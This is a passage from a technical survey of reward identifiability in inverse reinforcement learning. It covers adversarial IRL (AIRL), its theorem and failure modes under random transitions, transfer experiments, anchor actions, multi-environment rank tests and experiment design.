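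A state-only reward is usually identifiable in a random environment if each action has its own random transitions. With at least two actions and probabilities drawn independently from a continuous distribution such as the flat Dirichlet, the completeness condition holds with probability 1. It fails only if certain determinants, which are polynomials in the transition probabilities, are all zero. At least one of them is nonzero for a deterministic chain in which each state leads to itself or to the next one, since that chain satisfies the condition. A polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. If Fu and colleagues drew the transitions of their small random environments in this way, the reward there was identifiable.

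Large random environments make P − I well behaved, but demonstrations from them become less informative about the reward as the number of states grows. If the transition rows for two actions are drawn independently from the flat prior, the actions' expected next values typically differ by √(2/(|S| + 1)) times the standard deviation of V across states. If that standard deviation is 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a typical difference leads the expert to choose between the two actions with probabilities of about 0.58 and 0.42 when there are 16 states, as in their environments. With 900 states the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and an observer would need more than 2,000 visits to a state before the sampling error in the choice frequency was as small as the deviation from 0.5.

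## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning attempts the separation

Theorem 5.1 assumes a state-only reward that already reproduces the expert's policy, but does not show how to find one. Fu and colleagues propose AIRL for this. It needs demonstrations and a training environment in which to try out policies, but no table of transition probabilities, so it can run on simulated robots with too many states to list.

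### A classifier with a reward inside

AIRL adapts the idea of a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces imitations while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. In AIRL the real examples are the expert's transitions, and the imitations come from a learned policy π. The discriminator gives the probability that a transition came from the expert:

D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / ( exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s) ).

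Training the discriminator adjusts only f, because π(a|s) comes from the current policy. Suppose exp(f) is 0.5 for some move and the learned policy makes that move with probability 0.1. Then D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, so the move probably came from the expert. If the policy later makes the move with probability 0.5, D falls to 0.5 even though f has not changed.

The separation depends on the form that Fu and colleagues give to f:

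f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is the reward term, and h is a potential that is meant to absorb any shaping. A more general version uses g(s,a). Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust g and h by logistic regression, so that D is high for the expert's transitions and low for the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's transitions the reward log D − log(1 − D).
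4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The formula for D gives D/(1 − D) = exp(f)/π(a|s), so the reward in step 3 is f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy. The policy therefore maximises the total of f plus its own entropy, which is the maximum-entropy objective with λ = 1. Since f is g plus potential shaping, the best policy for f is also the best policy for g.

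An earlier design, which Fu and colleagues call GAN-GCL, classifies whole trajectories instead of single transitions. In their experiments it learned very poorly because its estimates were too noisy. Kang explains that the log-odds of a whole trajectory are, up to a constant, a sum of terms f − log π, one for each transition, and that AIRL keeps a single term. Keeping one term does not make D the exact classifier for a transition drawn from the trajectory model. AIRL's design is justified because its updates have the same form as those of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

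### What f contains at the optimum

Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the expert and the learned policy spend in state s, and let π_E be the expert's policy. If the discriminator sees equally many transitions from each, its best possible output for a transition is the expert's share of all transitions of that kind. The odds are then

D/(1 − D) = d_E(s)π_E(a|s)T(s'|s,a) / ( d_π(s)π(a|s)T(s'|s,a) ).

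The transition probabilities cancel. Setting the odds equal to exp(f)/π(a|s) gives

f(s,a,s') = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s)/d_π(s) ).

Once the learned policy matches the expert's, the last term is zero and D is 1/2 everywhere. Then f = log π_E(a|s), which is the soft advantage when λ = 1. If the expert has a different entropy weight λ, f is the soft advantage divided by λ, and the learned reward is also divided by λ.

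Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016, trains an unstructured discriminator, which is useless as a reward at its optimum because it outputs 1/2 for every move, good or bad. AIRL's discriminator also outputs 1/2 everywhere, but the formula for D contains π(a|s), so f has to equal the expert's log-probabilities. Kang points out that this is no new information, since anyone could get the same log-probabilities by counting the expert's choices. Recovering the reward requires a unique way to split them into g and h.

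### Theorem C.1

According to Theorem C.1 of Fu and colleagues, g is the true reward and h is the value function V, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy the decomposability condition, and training reaches the exact optimum.

With a state-only reward and a single possible next state, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). At the optimum, therefore,

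g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

for every possible transition. Collecting the terms gives

( g(s) − r(s) ) − ( h(s) − V(s) ) = −γ( h(s') − V(s') ).

The left side depends only on the current state and the right side only on the next one. By the separation lemma, both are constant when all states are linked. So h = V + c for some constant c, and substituting this back gives g = r + (1 − γ)c.

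The three-state environment with the wait action meets all the conditions. One exact solution has g equal to −0.848, 0.152 and −1.848 at S, A and B, and h equal to 0, 0.152 and −1.848. For the move from S to A, f = −0.848 + 0.9 × 0.152 − 0 = −0.711, which is the logarithm of the expert's probability of making that move, 0.491. The true values are 8.48, 8.63 and 6.63, and h equals these plus a constant, c = −8.48. The reward term g is too low by a tenth of 8.48, or 0.848, at every state, so the differences between states are correct.

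### When an assumption fails

If the reward term may depend on the action, the split is no longer unique. Kang shows that for any function h whatever, the choice

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s)

fits a deterministic environment perfectly. With h = 0, the "reward" is the soft advantage itself. If the true reward depends on the action but g may not, the difficulty is usually the opposite one, that no choice of g and h fits. Rawat and Rust consider the assumptions of Theorem C.1 rarely satisfied in economics, where the payoff normally depends on what people do. Restricting g can also make imitation worse. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, Fu and colleagues report an average score of 1839.8 for AIRL with g(s,a) and 891.9 with g(s), while the expert scored 1811.2. A state-only reward cannot charge for the effort of a movement, which may explain the gap, although they do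 not investigate it.

Without the decomposability condition, g and h can shift by different amounts in different groups of linked states. Kang adds that the demonstrations must also cover the environment. Training does not constrain h at states that never appear as next states, or g at states where the agent never acts. With a neural network and limited demonstrations, this can affect much of the state space. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), which uses AIRL as its first stage, warns that the learned reward may not generalise to states unlike those in the demonstrations.

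If training stops before the policy matches the expert's, the term log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)) is still part of f. It depends only on the state, so under the other assumptions of the theorem all of it ends up in g:

g(s) = r(s) + log( d_E(s)/d_π(s) ) + constant.

A state that the learned policy visits twice as often as the expert therefore has a reward too low by log 2, or 0.69. This error corrects the current policy during training, but it can mislead a new policy trained from scratch in another environment. Fu and colleagues describe a similar problem in practice, where rewards from the end of training overfit to the latest policy's behaviour and are hard to optimise afresh. To reduce the effect, they also train the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations.

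### The mismatch under random transitions

Random transitions cause a different difficulty. The target of the fit, log π_E(a|s), does not depend on the next state s', because the expert chooses an action before knowing s'. But f contains h(s'), so if an action can lead to several states, an exact fit is possible only if h is the same at all of them. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the soft advantage. That estimate would be accurate on average if h were the true value function, but training does not make h converge to it.

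Near the optimum, the logistic loss behaves like a squared error. For a given state and action, the average squared error of f is the square of its average error plus γ² times the variance of h(s'). This variance term is smaller when h varies less, so the fit is biased towards potentials that are too flat. Kang derives the same term for the squared temporal-difference error, a common loss for learning value functions from single transitions, and notes that more data does not remove it.

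A two-state example shows the effect. Action a leads to X and action b leads to Y, each with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent lands in the other state. The true reward is 1 at Y and 0 at X, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Both states offer the same options, so V(Y) − V(X) = 1. The log-odds of b are 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54, so the expert takes b with probability 0.63. The completeness condition holds, and an observer who knows the dynamics can divide 0.54 by 0.9 × 0.6 to recover the reward difference of 1 exactly.

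Suppose AIRL's policy has matched the expert's. The correct f would be −0.46 for b and −1.00 for a, wherever the agent lands. But f can distinguish the actions only by where they lead, so the best fit is close to an average over the actions that led to each state. About 87 per cent of arrivals at Y follow b, so the average for Y is −0.53. About 70 per cent of arrivals at X follow a, so the average for X is −0.84. The difference of 0.31 equals 0.9(h(Y) − h(X)), so h differs by only 0.35 between the two states, and so does g.

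The best policy for this reward takes b only 55 per cent of the time, so training moves the policy away from the expert's. The policy then visits Y less often than the expert, and the term log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)) raises the reward at Y. If the samples come from long runs, the two effects balance when g differs by about 0.5 and the policy takes b 57 per cent of the time. AIRL recovers about half the true difference in reward, although the demonstrations determine it completely. Rawat and Rust call the split approximate under random transitions, and the approximation is poor in this example.

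### Transition-aware variants

One remedy is to replace h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, train such a model alongside the discriminator and use

f(s,a) = g(s,a) + γE[h(s')] − h(s).

Neither side of the fit now depends on the realised next state, so an exact fit is possible if the model is accurate. With a state-only g, this change fixes the two-state example. The values of f for the two actions differ by 0.9 × 0.6 × (h(Y) − h(X)). This difference must equal 0.54, so h and g both differ by 1 between X and Y.

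Kang notes that the repair does not identify the reward when the data do not determine it. In the port environment, the rewards (2, 1, 0), (2, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 4) all still fit perfectly, each with its own h. The completeness condition is still necessary.

Zhan and colleagues also let the reward term depend on the action, so every potential fits in every environment. They prove that f gives the same policy as g under any dynamics, provided the expectation in f uses the dynamics the agent faces. If f keeps the old model in a new environment, it becomes the tabulated shaped reward that failed when the actions were swapped. Their method is designed for imitation in environments with random transitions. They report better scores than earlier methods on robot simulations of this kind, and promising scores on several Atari games. Those results are evidence that the fit improves, but they don't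 show whether g would transfer.

### The experiments of 2017

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings. In each, they trained an expert on a known reward, hid the reward from the learning algorithm, and then optimised the learned reward under changed dynamics.

In the small random environments, with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL recovered a transferable reward when it used g(s), but only a shaped advantage when it used g(s,a). It stored g and h as tables, so limited function approximation did not cause the difference.

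The successful recovery is consistent with the completeness condition, which almost surely holds if each action's transitions are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Four actions give three comparisons in each of the 16 states, or 48 in total, and these need to span only 15 dimensions. Theorem C.1 can't explain why AIRL found the reward, because it assumes deterministic dynamics. The mismatch between that assumption and the random transitions in these environments must have had little effect on the learned reward, or at least left the rewarded state with a clearly higher value than the others.

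The mismatch may also explain why the action-dependent version returned an advantage. If every action can lead to every state, an exact fit forces h to be constant, so g(s,a) must equal log π_E(a|s) plus a constant. This is the soft advantage up to a constant, and optimizing it reproduces the old policy under all dynamics. In a deterministic environment, the same algorithm could return any of infinitely many shaped rewards.

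In the maze with the moved wall, only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. GAN-GCL scored −40.2 (higher is better) with an action-dependent reward and −41.8 with a state-only one, and a policy copied from GAIL scored −29.9.

In the hardest test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. The average scores over five runs were as follows.

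| What was carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward from AIRL, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, unlike the sideways run in the demonstrations. With the alternatives, including AIRL with an action-dependent reward, it did not move forwards.

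These failures have different causes. When Fu and colleagues tested plain imitation on the intact ant, AIRL with g(s,a) scored 1238.6 and the expert 1537.9. AIRL had therefore largely solved its optimisation problem, which suggests that it failed on the disabled ant because the reward was not identified. GAN-GCL scored only 460.6 at imitation, so it had not learned to reproduce the behaviour even on the intact ant. Restricting its reward to the state made no difference, so its failure is one of optimisation. GAIL fails because it carries over a policy and has no reward to optimise again on the disabled ant.

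The gap between 130.3 and 315.5 is harder to attribute. The same policy optimiser, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), reached 315.5 with the true reward, so it could find a good gait. The learned reward may have been wrong because the ant's dynamics lack the necessary links, training stopped short of the optimum, or the class of rewards was too small. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a neural network for h in the robot tasks. A linear g leaves less room for unwanted shaping than the theorem allows, which may have helped transfer, but it may also have been unable to express the true reward. The experiment shows that the learned reward usefully favoured moving forwards, but not that AIRL recovered the true reward.

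### Later tests

Later papers often report that AIRL, used as a baseline, imitates the expert poorly. Zhang and colleagues list several of them in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, including the 2020 paper by Ni and colleagues on f-IRL. Poor imitation in the training environment is a failure of optimisation, because the policy has not reached the optimum that Theorem C.1 assumes. A method such as f-IRL, which matches the expert's state visits, may come closer to that optimum, but it cannot identify more about the reward, because two rewards with the same optimal policy also produce the same state visits.

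Other work replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which makes training much more efficient because it is off-policy, meaning that it reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. Zhang and colleagues cite studies by Arnob (2020), Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) and Hoshino and colleagues (2022) in which rewards learned this way still transferred poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' own imitation tests on four simulated robots, however, AIRL with SAC came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than AIRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh data.

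They attribute the poor transfer to SAC's entropy term, which according to their Theorem 1 makes the reward depend partly on the old policy. Their proof compares an expert whose objective omits entropy with a learner whose objective includes it. AIRL assumes a maximum-entropy expert, so the entropy term appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, and the theorem does not apply.

A better reason to suspect the entropy term is that the reward in AIRL's third step, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus, and SAC adds another. At the exact optimum, the reward is zero for every move, so an algorithm without its own bonus would leave the policy unchanged. SAC's bonus still rewards randomness, which moves the policy towards choosing all actions equally often. Training therefore does not settle at the expert's policy, and the error from unequal state visits remains in g. How much this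 matters depends on the weight of SAC's bonus. The effect on behaviour was probably small in those tests, since AIRL with SAC imitated well.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC. They tested this on five changes of environment. Three were mazes with different walls, including the original one, and the other two changed the ant, disabling its front legs in one and doubling the length of all its legs in the other. They tried all four combinations of PPO and SAC across the two stages, each with five random seeds.

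Learning the reward with PPO and then optimising it with SAC did best overall and nearly matched SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm optimised them afterwards. Using PPO in both stages worked well on the original maze but did worse than PPO followed by SAC elsewhere. Rewards saved at six different points late in training all transferred well, so the good results did not depend on a particular stopping point.

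This design distinguishes an inadequate reward from a failure to optimise an adequate one, which a single score could not do. If a reward learned with PPO does badly when re-optimised with PPO but well with SAC, the reward was adequate and the second stage of optimisation failed. If a reward learned with SAC does badly with both, the reward is at fault. The environment, demonstrations and class of rewards were the same, so the choice of algorithm must have made the difference. But the reward may still not be identified, because if several rewards explain the behaviour, two algorithms can imitate it equally well and still learn different ones. Deciding between these explanations would require checking the completeness condition in these environments, or testing whether repeated runs that all imitate perfectly recover the same reward.

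In their follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues rule out missing identification as the cause of the poor transfer, arguing that their rank condition almost always holds. This conclusion does not follow, because the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. They now attribute the poor transfer to the variance of off-policy training, which would be a failure of optimisation. Data from an old policy need reweighting by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, and they show that this ratio makes the updates noisier. However, SAC in its usual form does not reweight its data this way, so the calculation does not directly describe the algorithm they tested.

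The published algorithm transfers log D − log(1 − D) to the new environment as the reward, whereas Theorem C.1 identifies only g. At an exact optimum, the transferred reward is zero for every move, so a policy trained on it would learn nothing about the task. Either the experiments used a different reward from the published one, or their success depended on training that had not fully converged.

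*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) gives the learner demonstrations from different combinations of dynamics and goals, then tests it on a new combination whose dynamics and goal it has seen only separately. For example, the learner might see a robot with normal legs run at one speed and a robot with a damaged leg run at another, and then have to make the damaged robot run at the first speed. The learner also receives labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, along with a few states from an expert in the new combination.

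ConTraIRL trains two networks to describe each state. One description should depend on the dynamics and not on the goal, and the other on the goal and not on the dynamics. The reward for a state is high when both descriptions resemble those of expert states at the same stage. Gui and colleagues report that ConTraIRL had the highest normalised return among the methods they compared in all four robot simulations, and better returns and success rates on simulated assistive robots.

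This reward is not disentangled in the sense of Definition 5.1, because the dynamics are one of its inputs. The method's guarantee concerns how closely the learner's state visits match the expert's, and it assumes that the two kinds of description separate perfectly. A good score therefore shows that the method can recombine what it has seen. Better optimisation would not fix a failure on dynamics absent from the demonstrations, because the data contain no expert behaviour for those dynamics.

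Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the lack of identification by collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics. To limit the expert time this takes, their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for transfer to any dynamics, whose rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available. In their experiments, choosing the dynamics this way substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a transferable reward.

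## Separating rewards that depend on actions

A state-only reward must have the same value for every action in a state. This rules out most potentials (functions v of the state), which is why conditions on the dynamics can identify such a reward. A reward r(s,a) that depends on the action has no such constraint. By Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, every potential v gives a reward that explains the behaviour, whatever the transition probabilities are. The dynamics affect the alternative rewards, but there are always |S| free numbers, one for each state.

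When a task never ends and has at least two states, demonstrations from one environment cannot identify an unrestricted r(s,a) up to a constant. They leave one potential per state free, and only one of these degrees of freedom amounts to adding a constant to the reward. The two-state example with the actions *stay* and *move* satisfies the completeness condition, but both of its potentials remain free.

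The observer needs other information to determine the missing numbers. The observer may already know some of the rewards, see the expert act under a second set of conditions, see the expert work towards a deadline, or have reason to rule out most forms of reward.

### Anchor actions

An anchor action is an action in each state whose reward the observer takes as known in advance. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that anchors identify the reward in dynamic discrete choice, and Kang gives the argument in terms of soft values. With λ = 1, the choice rule for the anchor is

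log π(anchor|s) = r(s,anchor) + γE[V(s')|s,anchor] − V(s).

If the anchor's reward is zero, this becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s')|s,anchor] − log π(anchor|s).

The observer knows everything here except V, and there is one equation for each state. As with the soft Bellman equations, there is exactly one bounded solution. A state has a high value if the expert rarely settles for the anchor there or in the states to which the anchor leads. Once V is known, the other rewards follow from

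r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')|s,a].

In the two-state example, with *stay* as the anchor, both values come out as 6.931 and all four rewards as zero, which is correct.

The anchor may be a different action in each state, and its reward may be any known number. In Kang's example, a manager decides when to replace bus engines. Replacing the engine is the anchor, and the model specifies its cost.

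Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can fit. In a single environment, the model can fit every policy that gives all actions a positive probability, whatever anchor rewards are chosen. Behaviour in that environment therefore cannot show that an anchor reward is wrong.

### Predictions from a wrong anchor

Suppose the anchor's true reward is b(s), but the observer assumes it is zero. Let D(s) be the discounted total of b that the agent would collect from s by taking the anchor forever. Subtracting the two equations for V shows that the observer's values are too low by D(s). The learned reward is then

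r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[D(s')|s,a] − D(s).

The error in r̂ is averaged shaping with potential D, so r̂ reproduces the old behaviour exactly. But D can be much larger than the mistake in the anchor reward, because that mistake accumulates over time. With γ = 0.9, an anchor reward that is wrong by 1 at every step produces a potential of 10.

For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 in state Y and 0 in state X, whichever action it takes. An observer assumes that staying put has a reward of 0 in either state. Then D is 0 at X and 10 at Y, and the learned reward is 9 for moving from X to Y and −9 for moving back. The observer concludes that the agent is rewarded for entering Y and penalized for leaving it, but not rewarded for being there.

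The table gives the probability that the agent moves from X, as computed from the soft Bellman equations after four possible changes, or none.

| Change | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A toll of 1 for moving from X | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| The reward for moving from X halved | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Both actions at Y lead to X | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The toll is harmless because it adds the same known amount to the true and learned rewards. The two still differ by shaping, and the dynamics have not changed, so they predict the same behaviour. Halving one action's reward, however, also halves part of the error. The true reward for moving from X stays at 0, but the learned reward falls from 9 to 4.5.

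In the last row, the dynamics change. An agent with the learned reward then behaves as if its reward were

r(s,a) + γ(E_old[D(s')|s,a] − E_new[D(s')|s,a]),

where the two averages use the old and the new transition probabilities. The prediction is certain to be right if the change does not affect the average of D after any action. This holds for every change in the dynamics if b is constant, so the observer needs only to know that the anchor is worth the same everywhere.

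Rawat and Rust call such predictions counterfactuals. An economist who is unsure of the anchor's reward can still predict how a flat fee would change behaviour, provided the fee doesn't change the dynamics. Predicting the effect of new dynamics usually requires an anchor with a measured reward. Assuming by default that doing nothing has zero reward is risky, because doing nothing may be pleasant in one state and unpleasant in another.

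### Two environments or two discount factors

If an expert with the same reward acts under two sets of conditions, the observer has two expressions for that reward. Let T, γ, π and v be the dynamics, discount, policy and values in the first setting, and T̃, γ̃, π̃ and ṽ those in the second. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

λ log( π(a|s)/π̃(a|s) ) = γE_T[v(s')] − v(s) − γ̃E_T̃[ṽ(s')] + ṽ(s)

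for every state and action. The left side is known. There are |S||A| linear equations and 2|S| unknown values.

Cao and colleagues call the pair of settings value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γE_T[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃E_T̃[w̃(s')] for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. (If one is constant, so is the other.) Their Theorem 2 says that for a value-distinguishing pair, either no common reward explains both policies or the reward is identified up to a constant. The proof is ordinary linear algebra: any two solutions for the values differ by a solution of the equation above, and only constants solve it.

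Specifying two policies takes 2|S|(|A| − 1) numbers, but specifying a reward up to a constant takes only |S||A| − 1, so there may be no reward that fits both policies. An observer can therefore test whether the two experts share a reward. With 100 states and 4 actions, the data must satisfy 201 restrictions for them to share one.

Suppose we change the two-state example so that *stay* moves the agent and *move* keeps it in place. Suppose also that an error in the reward is shaping with potential Φ in the old environment and with potential Ψ in the new one. Let d = Φ(Y) − Φ(X) and e = Ψ(Y) − Ψ(X). Comparing the errors for the two actions at X gives γd = −γe, so e = −d. Comparing the errors for *stay* at Y and at X gives −(1 − γ)d = −(1 + γ)e = (1 + γ)d. Hence 2d = 0, so the potential is constant and the reward is identified.

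Changing the discount from γ to another value γ̃ also works. The same two comparisons give γd = γ̃e and (1 − γ)d = (1 − γ̃)e. Adding them gives d = e, and since γ ≠ γ̃, both must be zero.

The shaped reward in the original example fits an indifferent expert's behaviour perfectly. After the swap, an agent with that reward would take the action called *move* at X 86 per cent of the time. If the discount falls to 0.5 instead, the agent would take it 60 per cent of the time. An expert whose reward is zero would still take it 50 per cent of the time in both cases, so one further set of demonstrations is enough to rule out the shaped reward.

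Changing the discount also distinguishes the two explanations of why the helmsman halves his distance from a line. If he does so out of habit, he will halve it at any discount. If he dislikes distance and effort, he corrects only for the sake of later rewards, so at γ = 0 his average correction is zero. Cao and colleagues show that varying the discount is always enough in their class of linear-quadratic problems.

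An observer can rarely choose how much an expert values the future. But a fixed chance that the task ends after each step has the same effect as a lower discount factor, provided the expert's actions don't affect that chance. An experimenter could therefore tell participants that the task will continue after each step with probability 0.9 in one round and 0.5 in another.

### What has to stay the same

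Theorem 2 assumes that both experts have the same r(s,a), which depends on what counts as the same action. In the swap, the reward stayed attached to the names *stay* and *move*. This would fit an agent that chooses between two levers and prefers the feel of one. If the agent instead dislikes the effort of moving, its reward follows the movement when the names change. The second environment is then the first with different labels, so the second set of demonstrations adds no information and both potentials remain free.

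Rewards that depend on outcomes cause a similar problem. The captain's average reward for steering north changes with the risk of running aground, so r(s,a) differs between the two environments and Theorem 2 does not apply. An observer who fits a single r(s,a) to both sets of demonstrations may find no exact solution, or one that attributes the difference to the wrong source.

### A rank test

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the value-distinguishing condition into a rank test on one matrix. For each action a, let T₁ and T₂ be its transition matrices in the two environments. Place I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1 (Theorem 3). With n experts, a larger matrix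 of the same kind must have rank n|S| − 1.

Unlike the rank condition on P − I, this test keeps a separate row for each state and action.

In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. They also tested a grid of 100 squares in which a random move sometimes replaces the chosen one. Two experts facing random moves with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 were enough to recover an action-dependent reward up to a constant. Two experts in the same grid with different discount factors were also enough.

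If only the discount differs, Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is identified if and only if the completeness condition holds.

Suppose w − γ₁E[w(s')] = w̃ − γ₂E[w̃(s')] for every action, and let u = γ₁w − γ₂w̃. Rearranging gives E[u(s')|s,a] = w(s) − w̃(s), so u has the same expected next value under every action. Under the completeness condition, u is constant. Then w − w̃ is also constant, and because γ₁ and γ₂ differ, w and w̃ must each be constant.

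A second discount therefore does not help on the chessboard grid without walls. The grid that Rolland and colleagues used has walls at its edges and meets the condition.

### Features that no agent controls

Rolland and colleagues prove that any environment with an exogenous variable fails the rank test, however many experts the observer sees. An exogenous variable is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its own current value, such as the weather for a farmer or a market price for a small trader.

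Let z be the exogenous variable, and add any function δ(z) to the reward. The agent cannot influence z, so it receives the extra reward whatever it does. In every environment, this addition is potential-based shaping, with a potential Φ that solves γE[Φ(z')] − Φ(z) = δ(z). A solution exists because γ is below 1, and it may differ between environments. Demonstrations therefore cannot show, for example, whether a farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake.

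The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot control z. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the weaker question of when every reward that fits two experts also gives the right policy in a third environment. Their Theorem 11 compares ranks to show that this happens exactly when demonstrations from the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

They prove that a reward learned from two experts with different discounts in one environment transfers to any third discount if some action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the others, meaning that taking that action before or after any other gives the same distribution over states. This does not quite hold at the edges of their grid, but the reward still transferred to a new discount. They also give an example with two actions where the order matters and transfer fails.

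One experiment adds wind to the grid. The state includes the wind's direction, which is one of four. The wind pushes the agent one square, and its direction is redrawn at random at each step. Environments differ in how often each direction occurs. Each additional expert narrowed down the reward until there were four, and further experts did not narrow it any more. The reward was still not identified, but a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal under a new wind distribution.

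Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four experts are enough because the wind has four values. A calculation supports this if the wind recorded in the state is the one that pushes the agent. An error in the reward is shaping with some potential over positions and winds, and the expert's choices depend on the average of that potential over the next wind direction. If those choices determine this average at every position, up to a constant, then each new wind distribution rules out any potential whose average changes by more than a constant. The average is linear in the wind probabilities, and any distribution over four directions is a weighted sum of four independent ones, possibly with negative weights. If a potential's average changes by at most a constant across those four, the same holds for every other distribution, so further experts would rule out nothing more.

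The same calculation shows that the learned reward may not transfer to an environment where actions lead to different positions. In all of the environments above, the same position, wind and action lead to the same next position. For any function h of position, adding γh(next position) − h(position) to the reward therefore adds the same table of values in each environment, and no expert's behavior can rule it out. If someone then builds a wall across the grid, some of the next positions change, so the table no longer matches the formula and the learned reward may fail.

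The other experiment uses a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state has 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity, and productivity is exogenous. The two experts faced productivity shocks of different sizes, and the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed. That leaves 248 free numbers, including the harmless constant, but productivity can account for only 20 of them. Capital also adds ambiguity because it responds to investment in the same way in both environments. The rank test for transfer still succeeded for a third environment with much larger shocks.

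### Environments that the observer chooses

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can choose the dynamics. The agent's reward depends only on the state and has no entropy term, so the agent's choices show which option is better but not by how much. The observer can at best identify the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which they compare to a choice of units.

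If the observer can choose any dynamics, the experiments need only two actions. The first stage looks for the best state. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the remaining candidates, until one remains. A similar process of elimination finds the worst state.

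In the second stage, the agent in each remaining state chooses between staying there and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each experiment halves the uncertainty about every state's reward.

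For d states and accuracy ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). With 100 states, about 7 experiments find the best state, 7 find the worst, and 7 more place every other reward to within 0.01. (This counts experiments in which the observer learns the agent's whole policy, not the steps needed to observe it.)

Amin and Singh also consider experimenters who can choose only from a limited set of environments, since a real experimenter cannot, for example, make a mouse jump between opposite corners of a maze. They measure progress by the volume of possible rewards that the observations have ruled out. At each stage, their greedy method picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most additional volume, whatever the agent does. They prove that this method rules out almost as much as the best possible strategy while needing only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

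Tests of the idea used 10-by-10 mazes in which the observer places the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 in some square's reward, which is large enough to confuse the square worth 10 with one worth nothing.

Cao and colleagues contrast this with their own result that two environments are typically enough. The results differ mainly because Amin and Singh have no entropy term, so they have to find each margin by repeated bisection.

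### Deadlines

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. Suppose the expert makes N decisions, the reward function r(s,a) is the same at each of them, and nothing follows the last one. At the last decision, the expert therefore behaves as if γ were zero. At the one before, the expert also considers where each action leads. The observer thus sees decisions made under the same reward function but with different numbers of decisions remaining.

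In the two-state example, an agent that receives 1 in state Y and 0 in X chooses evenly between *stay* and *move* at its last decision, because it has already collected the reward for its current state. One decision earlier, it moves from X with probability 0.71. An agent rewarded for moving from X, but not for being in Y, would also favour moving at the last decision.

Let v(s) be the value of state s at the last decision. With λ = 1, the last choice gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), so only v is unknown. If the observer also sees the second-to-last choice from every state, its log-odds determine E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b] for each pair of actions. Under the completeness condition, these two decisions identify the reward up to a constant. Longer horizons can identify it even when the condition fails.

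*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) analyses the problem for deterministic dynamics with no reward after the last decision. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and any known final reward, assuming that every episode begins in the same state.

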